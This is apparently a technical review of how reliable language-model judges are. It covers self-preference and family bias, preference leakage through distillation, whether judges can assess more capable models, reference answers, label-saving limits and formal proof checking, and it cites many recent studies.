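Even a panel of outside judges is imprecise. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared their gold panel's verdicts with people's on 100 questions. The panel gave the stronger of two Llama models 66% of the wins and people gave it 63%, but the panel and people agreed on only 74% of individual verdicts. A panel error of 3 points would be larger than the DBG scores of several big models.

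Human work can provide a standard that doesn't depend on other models' preferences. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests, in which the models were graded against the same criteria as employees. In one task, Claude Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a chart, while an Epoch designer's version was clean and simple.

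If Fable 5.1 preferred its own chart to the designer's, its judgment would be wrong by an outside standard. That wouldn't be enough to show self-preference, because the model might favour AI-made work in general. Showing it other models' charts alongside its own would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

### What the bias does to an unseen competitor

When a new model competes against the judge's own model, Chen, Wang and colleagues' formula puts the new model ahead only if it is better by more than the bias, b. A value of b = 0.2 would turn an even match into a 55% win rate for the judge's model. A competitor that should win 53% of the time without the bias would appear to win 48% and rank below the judge's model, but one that should win 60% would appear to win 55% and still rank above it.

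In the DBG results, a judge's preference for its own answers reversed the ranking in one comparison but not in another. The gold panel gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B 49.0% of the wins against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while the DeepSeek model gave itself 53.8%, which reversed their order. The reasoning model QwQ-32B raised its own win rate against the same opponent from 92.4% to 93.0%, which left the order unchanged. The reversal is weak evidence about the two models, since a 51–49 split on 500 questions is effectively a tie. But leading models are often this close on benchmarks, and a shift of 4 points on HealthBench, let alone 10, could easily change their order.

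Using several judges reduces the effect of the bias. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol's judge contributed one of eight rankings, so its bias of 2.94 positions improved Sol's overall average by only 0.37, from 4.68 to 4.30. That still lifted Sol from fifth place to fourth, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5. Recalculating the ranking without each judge's verdicts on its own answers swaps these two models and leaves the other six in place.

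An unseen competitor has a further disadvantage on such a panel if it isn't also a judge, because it can't favour its own answers. Doing so improved the eight models' overall averages by a mean of 0.15 positions. That disadvantage would matter little against the Qwen models, which trailed the rest by almost two positions, but it is larger than the gap of 0.09 between Sol and Sonnet.

If a judge compares answers from two new models and wrote neither set, strict self-preference can't affect the result, but the judge may still favour the model whose answers more closely resemble its own.

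## Why do judges favour their own answers, and does this extend to related models?

The best-supported explanations for self-preference are that judges overrate text they find easy to predict and accept mistakes they would make themselves. Both tendencies extend to related models. In a test of four model families, judges gave their own family's answers 3 to 8 percentage points more support than other judges did. A judge can also favour another company's model if that model learned from the judge's text. There is much less evidence that judges penalize a model merely because its family is new to them.

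### Do judges recognize their own text?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that models prefer their own text because they recognize it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles. They then showed each model one of its own summaries and one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. Llama 2 couldn't tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

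Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples, which raised the models' accuracy at recognising their own outputs above 90%. Across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, followed the same trend.

The main weakness is that the recognition and preference questions both ask the model to choose between the same two summaries, in almost the same format. A model that has learned to pick its own summary for one question may do the same for the other, even if recognition plays no part in its normal judging. The versions trained on unrelated tasks show that the two scores move together, but not that one causes the other. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully established causation, and they didn't control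 for the summaries' quality.

Pombal and colleagues found a similar association in nine newer open models. When judges identified their own code on LiveCodeBench, they were 1.88 times as likely to credit it with passing a test it had failed as they were for unrelated models' code. When they failed to identify their own code, the ratio was 0.72. The difference was much smaller on IFEval, where the ratios were 1.16 and 1.09. Familiarity could also produce this pattern, if judges are more likely both to identify code as their own and to pass it when it resembles what they would write.

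### Familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that judges don't need to recognize their own text, because they favour any text they find easy to predict. The usual measure of this is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | preceding text))

N is the number of tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of one half. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, because it tends to generate tokens to which it assigns high probability.

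Wataoka and colleagues compared the verdicts of six open models with human votes from Chatbot Arena, grouping pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. Four of the models favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, these four chose an answer about equally often whether or not they had written it.

GPT-4 showed by far the strongest self-preference in the study, but Wataoka and colleagues couldn't test whether perplexity explained it because they couldn't obtain GPT-4's perplexities. They did find the same excessive sensitivity to perplexity in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, but the human votes didn't cover those models' own answers, so this result doesn't link the sensitivity to self-preference.

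Pombal and colleagues tested the familiarity explanation more directly by comparing only outputs that had low perplexity for the judge. If familiarity were the whole cause, the self-preference ratio should have fallen to about 1. It was 0.94 on IFEval and 1.03 on HealthBench, but 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, so familiarity does not fully explain the bias on code.

### Being told who wrote the answer

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with no model-written text. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements, such as events and characters, from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7. Although every model used the same sentences, their choices differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

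Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. The average preference fell to 0.003 points. Judges varied widely, so this average may hide differences between them.

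Telling a judge that a selection was its own, rather than another model's, raised the score by 0.43 points, regardless of which model had made it. Six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled "own", and lower scores to those labelled "other", than they gave without labels. In a second test, on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.1.

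Labels can't explain self-preference in ordinary blind evaluations, and showing the models' names made little difference in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues.

Chae and colleagues argue that their unlabelled result also counts against familiarity as an explanation, because a judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But they didn't measure perplexity. The sentences came from a fixed list and appeared in random order, so a judge may not have found its own selections much easier to predict than the others.

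### Shared mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at whether judges favour models that make the same mistakes as they do. Their similarity measure, CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question. Chance agreement is what that probability would be for two unrelated models with the same accuracies as the pair. Suppose two models each give the right answer 60% of the time and every question has five options. By chance, both are right 36% of the time and both choose the same wrong option 4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × ¼), so chance agreement is 40%. If observed agreement is 70%, κ is (0.70 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.5.

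Nine judges then decided whether 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions were correct, without seeing an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between score and similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after adjustment for the models' true accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on the multiple-choice versions of the questions Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

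Part of this correlation follows from the design, because a judge without an answer key will tend to accept any mistake it would make itself. Roytburg and colleagues separated this same problem from self-preference.

### From one model to its family

*Family preference* is a judge's tendency to favour models from its own developer or lineage. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured it in four open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge assessed its own answers, which rules out strict self-preference.

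The table shows how often judges favoured each family's answers. A pair counts as half a win for each side when reversing the order of the answers changed the judge's choice. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other three judges | Extra support from its own judge | Its judge's average support for other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
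| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 46.0% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 48.6% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 48.6% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | 50.1% |

Awuni and colleagues found that judges favoured their own model family in all four families tested, by an average of 6.7 points. They compared different judges' support for the same family, which cancels the family's average quality. Comparing one judge's support for its own family with its support for the others confuses bias with quality. On that comparison, the Qwen judge seems very biased, at 62.0% against 46.0%, and the Yi judge not biased at all, but Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

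Adjusting for quality, length and style in a regression hardly changed the family effect. Adding human verdicts on a subset of the pairs didn't reduce it either, although the annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

The family coefficient did fall by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, when the regression included how predictable the judge found each answer. In an otherwise even match, that would lower the win rate of a model from the judge's family from about 57% to about 53%. Judges gave the tokens in their own family's answers an average probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for other families' answers. Familiarity therefore seems to be an important part of family preference, but the result doesn't show that it causes 61% of the effect. Something else, such as similar training data, could both make a related model's answers more predictable and lead the judge to prefer them.

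The size of the effect is also uncertain. Judges gave inconsistent verdicts on 55% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and including these pairs makes any preference look smaller. On the remaining pairs, the family effect was 21 points, but some judges contributed many more of those pairs than others. Removing the Qwen judge from the main analysis reduced the average effect from 6.7 to 3.7 points.

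In Pombal and colleagues' results for newer models, family preference varies much more. GPT-5 was 11.9 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code came from its relative GPT-oss-120B as when it came from unrelated models, though GPT-5's accuracy on unrelated code again inflates the ratio. The two Claude judges had ratios of 1.6 and 1.7. On HealthBench, both Llama judges were stricter with each other's answers than with those of unrelated models.

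### Models that learned from a judge's relative

*Preference Leakage* tested whether judges favour "student" models from other families that were trained on the judges' text. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Each set of answers was used to train one copy of Mistral-7B and one of Qwen2.5-14B. The same three models then judged the students.

The study's score compares the win rate that a student gets from its own teacher with the rate it gets from the rival student's teacher:

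score = (own teacher's rate − average of the two rates) / average of the two rates

The published figure averages this over both students. If a student's two win rates average 50%, a score of 23.6% means it wins 61.8% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38.2% when the other student's teacher judges.

| Teachers, who also judge | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
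| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large scores involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no favouritism when judging each other's students, perhaps because the two models have similar preferences. Training on a judge's text therefore does not automatically produce the bias.

With Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the bias was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. The bias score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The older judges' verdicts may also have been noisier, which would lower the score even if their preferences were the same. The bias hardly fell when a student copied the judge's style indirectly, by learning from a model that had learned from the judge. That student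 still scored about 20%.

Judges did no better than chance when asked to identify their students' answers, so this favouritism doesn't seem to require recognition. A small text classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, which suggests that the teachers had left detectable traces in the students' writing.

If a judge accurately assesses a student model that is new to it but familiar in style, that may be weak evidence that it would accurately assess a model with an unfamiliar style.

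### Are unfamiliar families at a disadvantage?

A new model is at a disadvantage when it competes against a judge's relatives, because the judge gives them extra support and only one answer can win each comparison. If that judge worked alone, the average effect of 6.7 points reported by Awuni and colleagues would apply in full. In a panel of four judges with only one related to the competing model, the effect would shrink to about 1.7 points.

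A disadvantage against other unrelated models is harder to establish, and none of these studies varied familiarity while holding quality fixed. The closest evidence is Awuni and colleagues' regression, in which more predictable answers won more often even after adjusting for family. An answer whose predictability relative to its rival is one standard deviation below average would win an estimated 46% or so of otherwise even matches. If a new family's text is hard for every judge to predict, its models could lose support across a panel. But unpredictable text may also be worse in ways that the adjustments missed.

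Some judges in Pombal and colleagues' HealthBench test seem to have had trouble telling good answers from bad ones, whichever family wrote them. This is easy to mistake for a penalty on outside models. All eight judges from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families underrated GPT-5 relative to their usual severity, by up to 12.5 points. But OpenAI's own GPT-oss-120B also underrated it, by 2.0 points, while both Claude judges overrated it slightly. GPT-5 gave the best answers in the test, and most of the judges that underrated it also overrated the two weakest models.

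### Which remedies work?

The table gives measured effects for several remedies. The measures differ, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Remedy | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting answers to remove style | Leakage score, students of GPT-4o and Gemini | 17.5% | 9.0% |
| Paraphrasing answers | GPT-4's error bias towards its students | 17.8 | 18.7 |
| Adjusting verdicts with a held-out set | Same error bias | 17.8 | 7.3 |
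| Panel of five families | Ratio for GPT-5's own code | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Panel of five families | Ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's own code | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Hiding the models' names prevents the label effect that Chae and colleagues measured, but the text can still reveal its author. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that small changes to the wording reduced judges' preference for their own inferior answers. Rewording couldn't remove the bias completely, because judges also favour answers that express opinions they share, and changing those opinions would change the answer being evaluated.

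This limit may help explain the mixed results for rewriting in *Preference Leakage*. Removing style halved the gap between judges for one pair of teachers, but only reduced it from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. Paraphrasing didn't reduce the error bias, which measures how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favours its students than wrongly rejects them, compared with human verdicts. Rewriting may therefore make judges agree more without making them more accurate.

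Combining judges from several model families reduces the influence of preferences particular to any one judge. In Pombal and colleagues' test on code, a majority vote of five judges significantly reduced the self-preference ratio for four of them. GPT-5's ratio remained high, perhaps because its rare failures are hard for any judge to detect. On IFEval, no individual judge's reduction was significant.

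Pombal and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of a panel's judges matters more than the diversity of their model families, but their regression doesn't show what makes a panel less biased. It predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio of the panel's combined verdict, and it associates more accurate panels with *higher* ratios.

Panels can't remove errors that their members share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is

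k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

where k is the number of judges and φ is the correlation. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. The problem may get worse as models improve. Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

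Excluding judges related to the competing models removes the direct family advantage. Awuni and colleagues found that dropping one family's judge from a balanced panel altered between 2% and 13% of outcomes. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family exclusively for judging, but warns that overlapping training data may preserve the bias. Exclusion also requires knowing which models are related, and although a developer can check a competitor's family name, they seldom know which model wrote its training data.

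## Can a judge assess a system more capable than itself?

A judge can assess a more capable system if checking an answer is easier than producing it, or if the judge has a correct answer to compare it with. When neither condition holds, its verdicts can be little better than chance. Formal proof checkers avoid the problem, but few tasks have such a checker.

### Why checking might be easier, and why it might not

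Many answers are easier to check than to find. Finding the two primes whose product is 8,633 takes a search, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. A judge needs to find only one mistake to reject a mathematical proof. If most tasks worked like this, a judge could stay useful long after the generators had become more capable than it.

The multiplication check works because the question itself contains a test that any right answer must pass. If the question is how a lease affects a company's accounts, a judge that doesn't know the accounting rule has no such test. It may reward a mistake that looks convincing, or mark down a right answer that disagrees with its own wrong one. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that a language model's verdict on an answer fails to track correctness for structural reasons, which is a problem for any method that trains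 a model on its own verdicts.

Dorner and colleagues prove that the second kind of error always fully reverses the ranking of models when the task has two possible answers and each model is right whenever the judge is. Suppose a judge uses its own answers to 100 true-or-false questions as the answer key, and 80 of them are right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. A disagrees with the key on 5 questions and scores 95, while B disagrees on 15 and scores 85. The better model scores lower because every improvement over the judge counts as a mistake.

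In practice, a stronger model sometimes misses questions that a weaker one gets right. Llama 3 70B is 79% accurate on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Using its answers as the key to grade ten leading models badly distorted their ranking but didn't reverse it.

### Judging and solving on JudgeBench

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on 350 pairs of answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the benchmark includes only questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Each pair has one right and one wrong answer, both by GPT-4o.

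They also had four models solve the same problems. The table compares three of these models as solvers and as judges.

| Model | All: solving | All: judging | Mathematics: solving | Mathematics: judging | Programming: solving | Programming: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
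| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge solutions is closely tied to its ability to solve the problem. The two scores match well overall, but models were better at judging than solving in mathematics and much worse at judging than solving in programming. The prompt also required each judge to write its own answer before comparing the two it was given, so judging included solving by design.

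The judging scores are consistent accuracies, but they also credit a judge that is right in one order and undecided in the other. With a simpler prompt, GPT-4o scored 50.9%, about twice the 25% that random verdicts without ties would get, although Tan and colleagues describe its score as no better than random guessing. The score doesn't prove skill, though, because a judge that always followed an irrelevant cue, such as length, could also get about 50%.

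Different baselines complicate the comparison between reward models and prompted judges. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers doesn't affect its verdict, and guessing would score 50%. A reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, while the general 8-billion-parameter model scored 40.9% as a prompted judge. Part of that 21-point gap comes from the scoring rule. But 62.3% is clearly above 50%, so a judge built from a weak model could extract some information from a much stronger model's answers.

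Which model is more capable depends on the question, so a model that is weaker overall can be the better judge of questions that a stronger one finds hard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a better judge of GPT-4o's answers than GPT-4o was, but on a second set of 270 pairs, written by Claude, GPT-4o scored 53.9% and Claude 44.8%. Selection explains much of this reversal, since the second set contains only questions on which Claude was unreliable.

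Models that reason at length did best on the pairs generated by GPT-4o, and o3-mini at its highest setting scored 80.9%. But these judges were more capable than GPT-4o, and JudgeBench's published scores include no models released after early 2025.

### Judging proofs that the judge couldn't write

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with newer generators. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of the problems ask for a proof, so a judge can't simply compare final answers. Human experts, most with advanced degrees in mathematics, marked all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it was insufficiently justified or relied on an earlier mistake.

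Pandit and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so guessing scores 50%. A solution counts as correct only if every step is correct.

| Judge | Single steps | Whole solutions | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 78.2% | 53.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 75.2% | 83.9% | 46.1% |
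| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 58.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3% | 57.0% | 49.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4's results support the view that checking is easier than solving. Only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct, yet it judged whole solutions with 78.2% balanced accuracy. The small open model gpt-oss-20B did even better. Both were worse at locating the first error than at judging whole solutions, so they probably rejected some flawed solutions for the wrong reason.

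The weak judges erred by marking nearly every step as correct. Given this tendency, GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it identified about 98% of the correct steps but only about 14% of the wrong ones. Such a judge gives every generator a high score, which makes strong and weak generators look more alike than they are.

### What a reference answer adds

A judge that can't solve a problem may still be able to compare a response with a correct solution. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 160 questions written by finance professionals and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older chatbot benchmark. Six models answered the questions, and human annotators marked the 1,200 responses. Five of the models then acted as judges.

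The table shows how well the judges agreed with the annotators when choosing between a right and a wrong response. The figures are Cohen's κ, averaged over the five judges from the published results.

| The judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Wrong | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.74 |

Without a reference, the judges were only slightly better than chance on questions they had answered wrongly. The difficulty of these questions may explain part of this result but can't explain all of it, because a correct reference restored most of the agreement on the same responses. GPT-4o's κ rose from 0.30 to 0.83. Qwen 2.5 7B with human-written references often judged better than GPT-4o without them.

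A reference must be correct to help a judge, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement with the annotators was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified. Agreement was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately edited to be wrong. Checking a model's answer can therefore replace much of the work of writing a reference, but using an unchecked reference may be worse than using none.

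The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier. Work from 2026 finds that the problem persists and that references don't fully solve it. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) supports its title with experiments in three languages. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. The researchers created these conflicts by swapping in different reference answers. But if judges also fail to follow correct references, a reference will help least when the judge is confidently wrong.

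Reference answers also take time to produce. Each finance question and its answer took about an hour to write and verify, and questions that challenge a newer model would presumably take longer.

### From easy problems to hard ones

People can label easy problems more reliably than hard ones, so it would be useful if a judge could learn from easy problems and then assess solutions to hard ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this idea. It trained reward models only on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. The generators, from a family of mathematical language models called Llemma, also learned only from these levels. The test covered all five levels.

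Some of the reward models scored each step of a solution, some scored the final result, and some did both. Sun and colleagues used the scores in weighted voting. The generator writes many solutions to a problem, and each possible answer a receives the total

V(a) = Σ r(solution), summed over the solutions that end in a

where r is the reward model's score. Suppose five solutions give the answer 12 with an average score of 0.2, and three give 15 with an average score of 0.6. An ordinary majority vote picks 12, but the weighted totals are 1.0 and 1.8, so weighted voting picks 15. The reward model doesn't have to be right about every solution. It only has to score right solutions higher often enough to change some votes.

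This method raised a 34-billion-parameter generator's accuracy to 52.5% with 1,024 solutions per problem. Majority voting over 256 solutions without a reward model reached at most 46.4%, even when the generator had trained on all five levels. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on easy problems brought a 7-billion-parameter generator to 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for the best supervised fine-tuning on all levels. Sun and colleagues report that the reward models helped especially on the hard problems.

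The result shows that a judge's training can carry over to harder questions. It is weaker evidence about more capable systems, because the generators and reward models came from the same base models. Singh and colleagues tested generalization to more capable systems more directly. Their judges learned from weak models' responses and kept most of their accuracy on strong models' responses.

Later evidence suggests that the gap between a judge and the system it assesses can be too large. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a reward model that scores individual steps, scored 78.3 for finding first errors on the older benchmark ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. The questions, generators and grading standard all differ between the two benchmarks, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. Pandit and colleagues also point out that such reward models estimate whether a step could lead to a correct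 final answer. In a proof, though, every step has to be justified in its own right.

Training directly on hard problems may work better than training on easy ones when the judge is good enough. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), models trained on hard-to-verify problems scored 43.4 when a language model judged their answers without reference answers. Models trained on easy-to-verify problems with a rule-based check against reference answers scored 39.6. Models trained on hard-to-verify problems with the rule-based check scored 35.7, which the paper attributes to less accurate rewards.

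### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

An evaluator who doesn't trust a judge can use a small sample of ground-truth labels to estimate the judge's average error and subtract it. Dorner and colleagues prove that this can at most halve the number of ground-truth labels needed when the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation.

Suppose each output is either good or bad, and the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on it. Let b be the share of the model's outputs that are good, r the share of verdicts that agree with the ground truth, and ρ the correlation between verdicts and ground truth. Even with unlimited verdicts, the best correction multiplies the value of each label by at most

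τ = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

If 0.5 ≤ r ≤ b, then ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so τ can't exceed 2.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator labels a random sample of outputs and wants an estimate that is unbiased whatever errors the judge makes. It also treats agreement as a measure of the judge's ability that can be compared with the model's score, which makes most sense when judging the task is about as hard as doing it.

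Intuitively, a strong model rarely fails, so the evaluator needs the judge mainly to find the few failures. If the judge errs at least as often as the model fails, those failures will be hard to tell apart from the judge's own mistakes.

Take a model that is right on 900 of 1,000 questions. Estimating its accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point takes 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.01² = 900 labels without a judge. Here is what four hypothetical judges could save:

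| Agreement | Failures caught (of 100) | Right answers rejected (of 900) | ρ² | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 | – | 900 |
| 90% | 50 | 50 | 0.20 | 722 |
| 90% | 100 | 100 | 0.44 | 500 |
| 98% | 90 | 10 | 0.79 | 189 |

The first judge approves everything, so it agrees with the ground truth 90% of the time but is useless because it catches no failures. The third catches every failure but rejects an equal number of correct answers, so only half of its rejections are right. The fourth makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model, so the theorem's limit doesn't apply and the saving is much larger.

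The measured savings were usually modest. In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MMLU with yes-or-no verdicts, τ exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared pairs of responses, τ sometimes came close to 2 but never exceeded it. In such comparisons a model may win only half the time, so a judge can easily satisfy r > b, and the theorem then doesn't apply. Even so, if wins and losses are equally common and the judge's errors are symmetrical, ρ = 2r − 1, so τ exceeds 2 only when agreement is above about 85%.

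A judge can most clearly assess a more capable system when the task is much easier to judge than to do. Another option is to train a specialized judge where plenty of labelled data exist. Concentrating labels on certain kinds of question can also help, but in Dorner and colleagues' tests it rarely reduced the number of labels needed by more than a factor of two for leading models.

An evaluator can also accept an estimate that could be biased, depending on how the judge behaves. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of correct and false approval into the estimate. If evaluators knew these rates for a new model, they could calculate its true score from the verdicts alone. But the rates usually come from older models, and the estimate will be wrong if the judge's error rates differ on the new one.

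### When the answer key is wrong

The theorem assumes the labels are correct, which becomes less certain as models approach or overtake the experts who write the answer keys. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and computing tools, solved 49.

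The model's score was lower at first because several more of its answers disagreed with the experts' solutions. Chandra and colleagues then consulted the experts, which revealed subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected these, all the disputed answers turned out to be right. The disagreements exposed the errors, so a mistake that the model shared with an expert could have gone unnoticed.

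Errors in an answer key lower the scores of the best models the most. If 5 of 50 solutions in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores 45. A model that correctly solves 30 problems loses about 3 points, assuming its correct answers are spread evenly across the problems. Among the best models, the ranking may depend more on mistakes in the key than on the models' abilities.

Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading revealed broken physics evaluations and that leading benchmarks were close to saturation.

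Chandra and colleagues avoided using an LLM judge because they considered it an extra source of error. Physicists often write the same formula in different notation, so a program can't always tell whether two formulas match. The team therefore added specific values to the questions. One problem originally asked for the rate at which axions, hypothetical particles, turn into light in a material. The revised version also gives the particle's mass, its speed and the material's properties, so the answer is a number that a program can compare with the key. Numerical answers remove the need for a judge, but they leave the reasoning unchecked and don't protect against errors in the key.

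### Proof checkers, and tasks that have nothing like them

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, offers a much stronger check. An author writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic. Style and reputation have no effect on the result, and the kernel doesn't need to be able to discover proofs. It can check a proof from a model far more capable than any existing judge in the same way it checks a student's exercise. Chandra and colleagues cite solutions by AI agents, including one to the "dying percolation conjecture", an important open problem, which has a Lean version.

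People still have to check that the formal theorem matches what they meant. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a careless translation of a statement about subtraction can be true for the wrong reason, and the kernel would accept a valid proof of it. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, but checking it takes mathematical judgment.

Most other checks cover less of what matters:

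| Task | What a program can check | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Every step | Whether the theorem says what people meant |
| Calculation | The final number, given a correct key | The reasoning |
| Program | Behaviour on the tested inputs | Other inputs, readability |
| Proof in ordinary language | Little | Every step |
| Translation, summary or essay | Length, format, required terms | Meaning, accuracy and style |

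Some important work falls almost entirely in the last column. Chandra and colleagues note that physicists must choose interesting problems before they can calculate anything. In their experience, AI agents tend to propose problems that focus too much on uninteresting details. No program can verify that opinion, and physicists only partly agree on which problems are interesting.

Expert opinion can be an unreliable standard even in a formal examination. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar-exam answer that three human examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave 1 point objected that the answer left out the decisive legal provision. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave the answer between 5.5 and 6, close to the human average of 5.3. That agreement doesn't show how many points the answer should have lost for the omission.

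## How should a judge be tested and corrected for a new system?

The most reliable way to test a judge on a new system is to compare its verdicts with ground truth for a random sample of that system's outputs. Developers can then use the same labels to correct the judge's estimate of the system's quality. Error rates measured on an older system are a poor substitute, because correcting with them can make a wrong ranking worse. Before the new system exists, developers can estimate how accurate the judge will be by testing it on systems they left out of its training data.

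### Designing a held-out-generator test

Most tests of judges split the data at random. If 20 generators each wrote 1,000 responses, a random split puts responses from all 20 in both the training set and the test set. The test then measures how well the judge does on new responses from generators it was trained on, which is why Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding some generators out of the training set.

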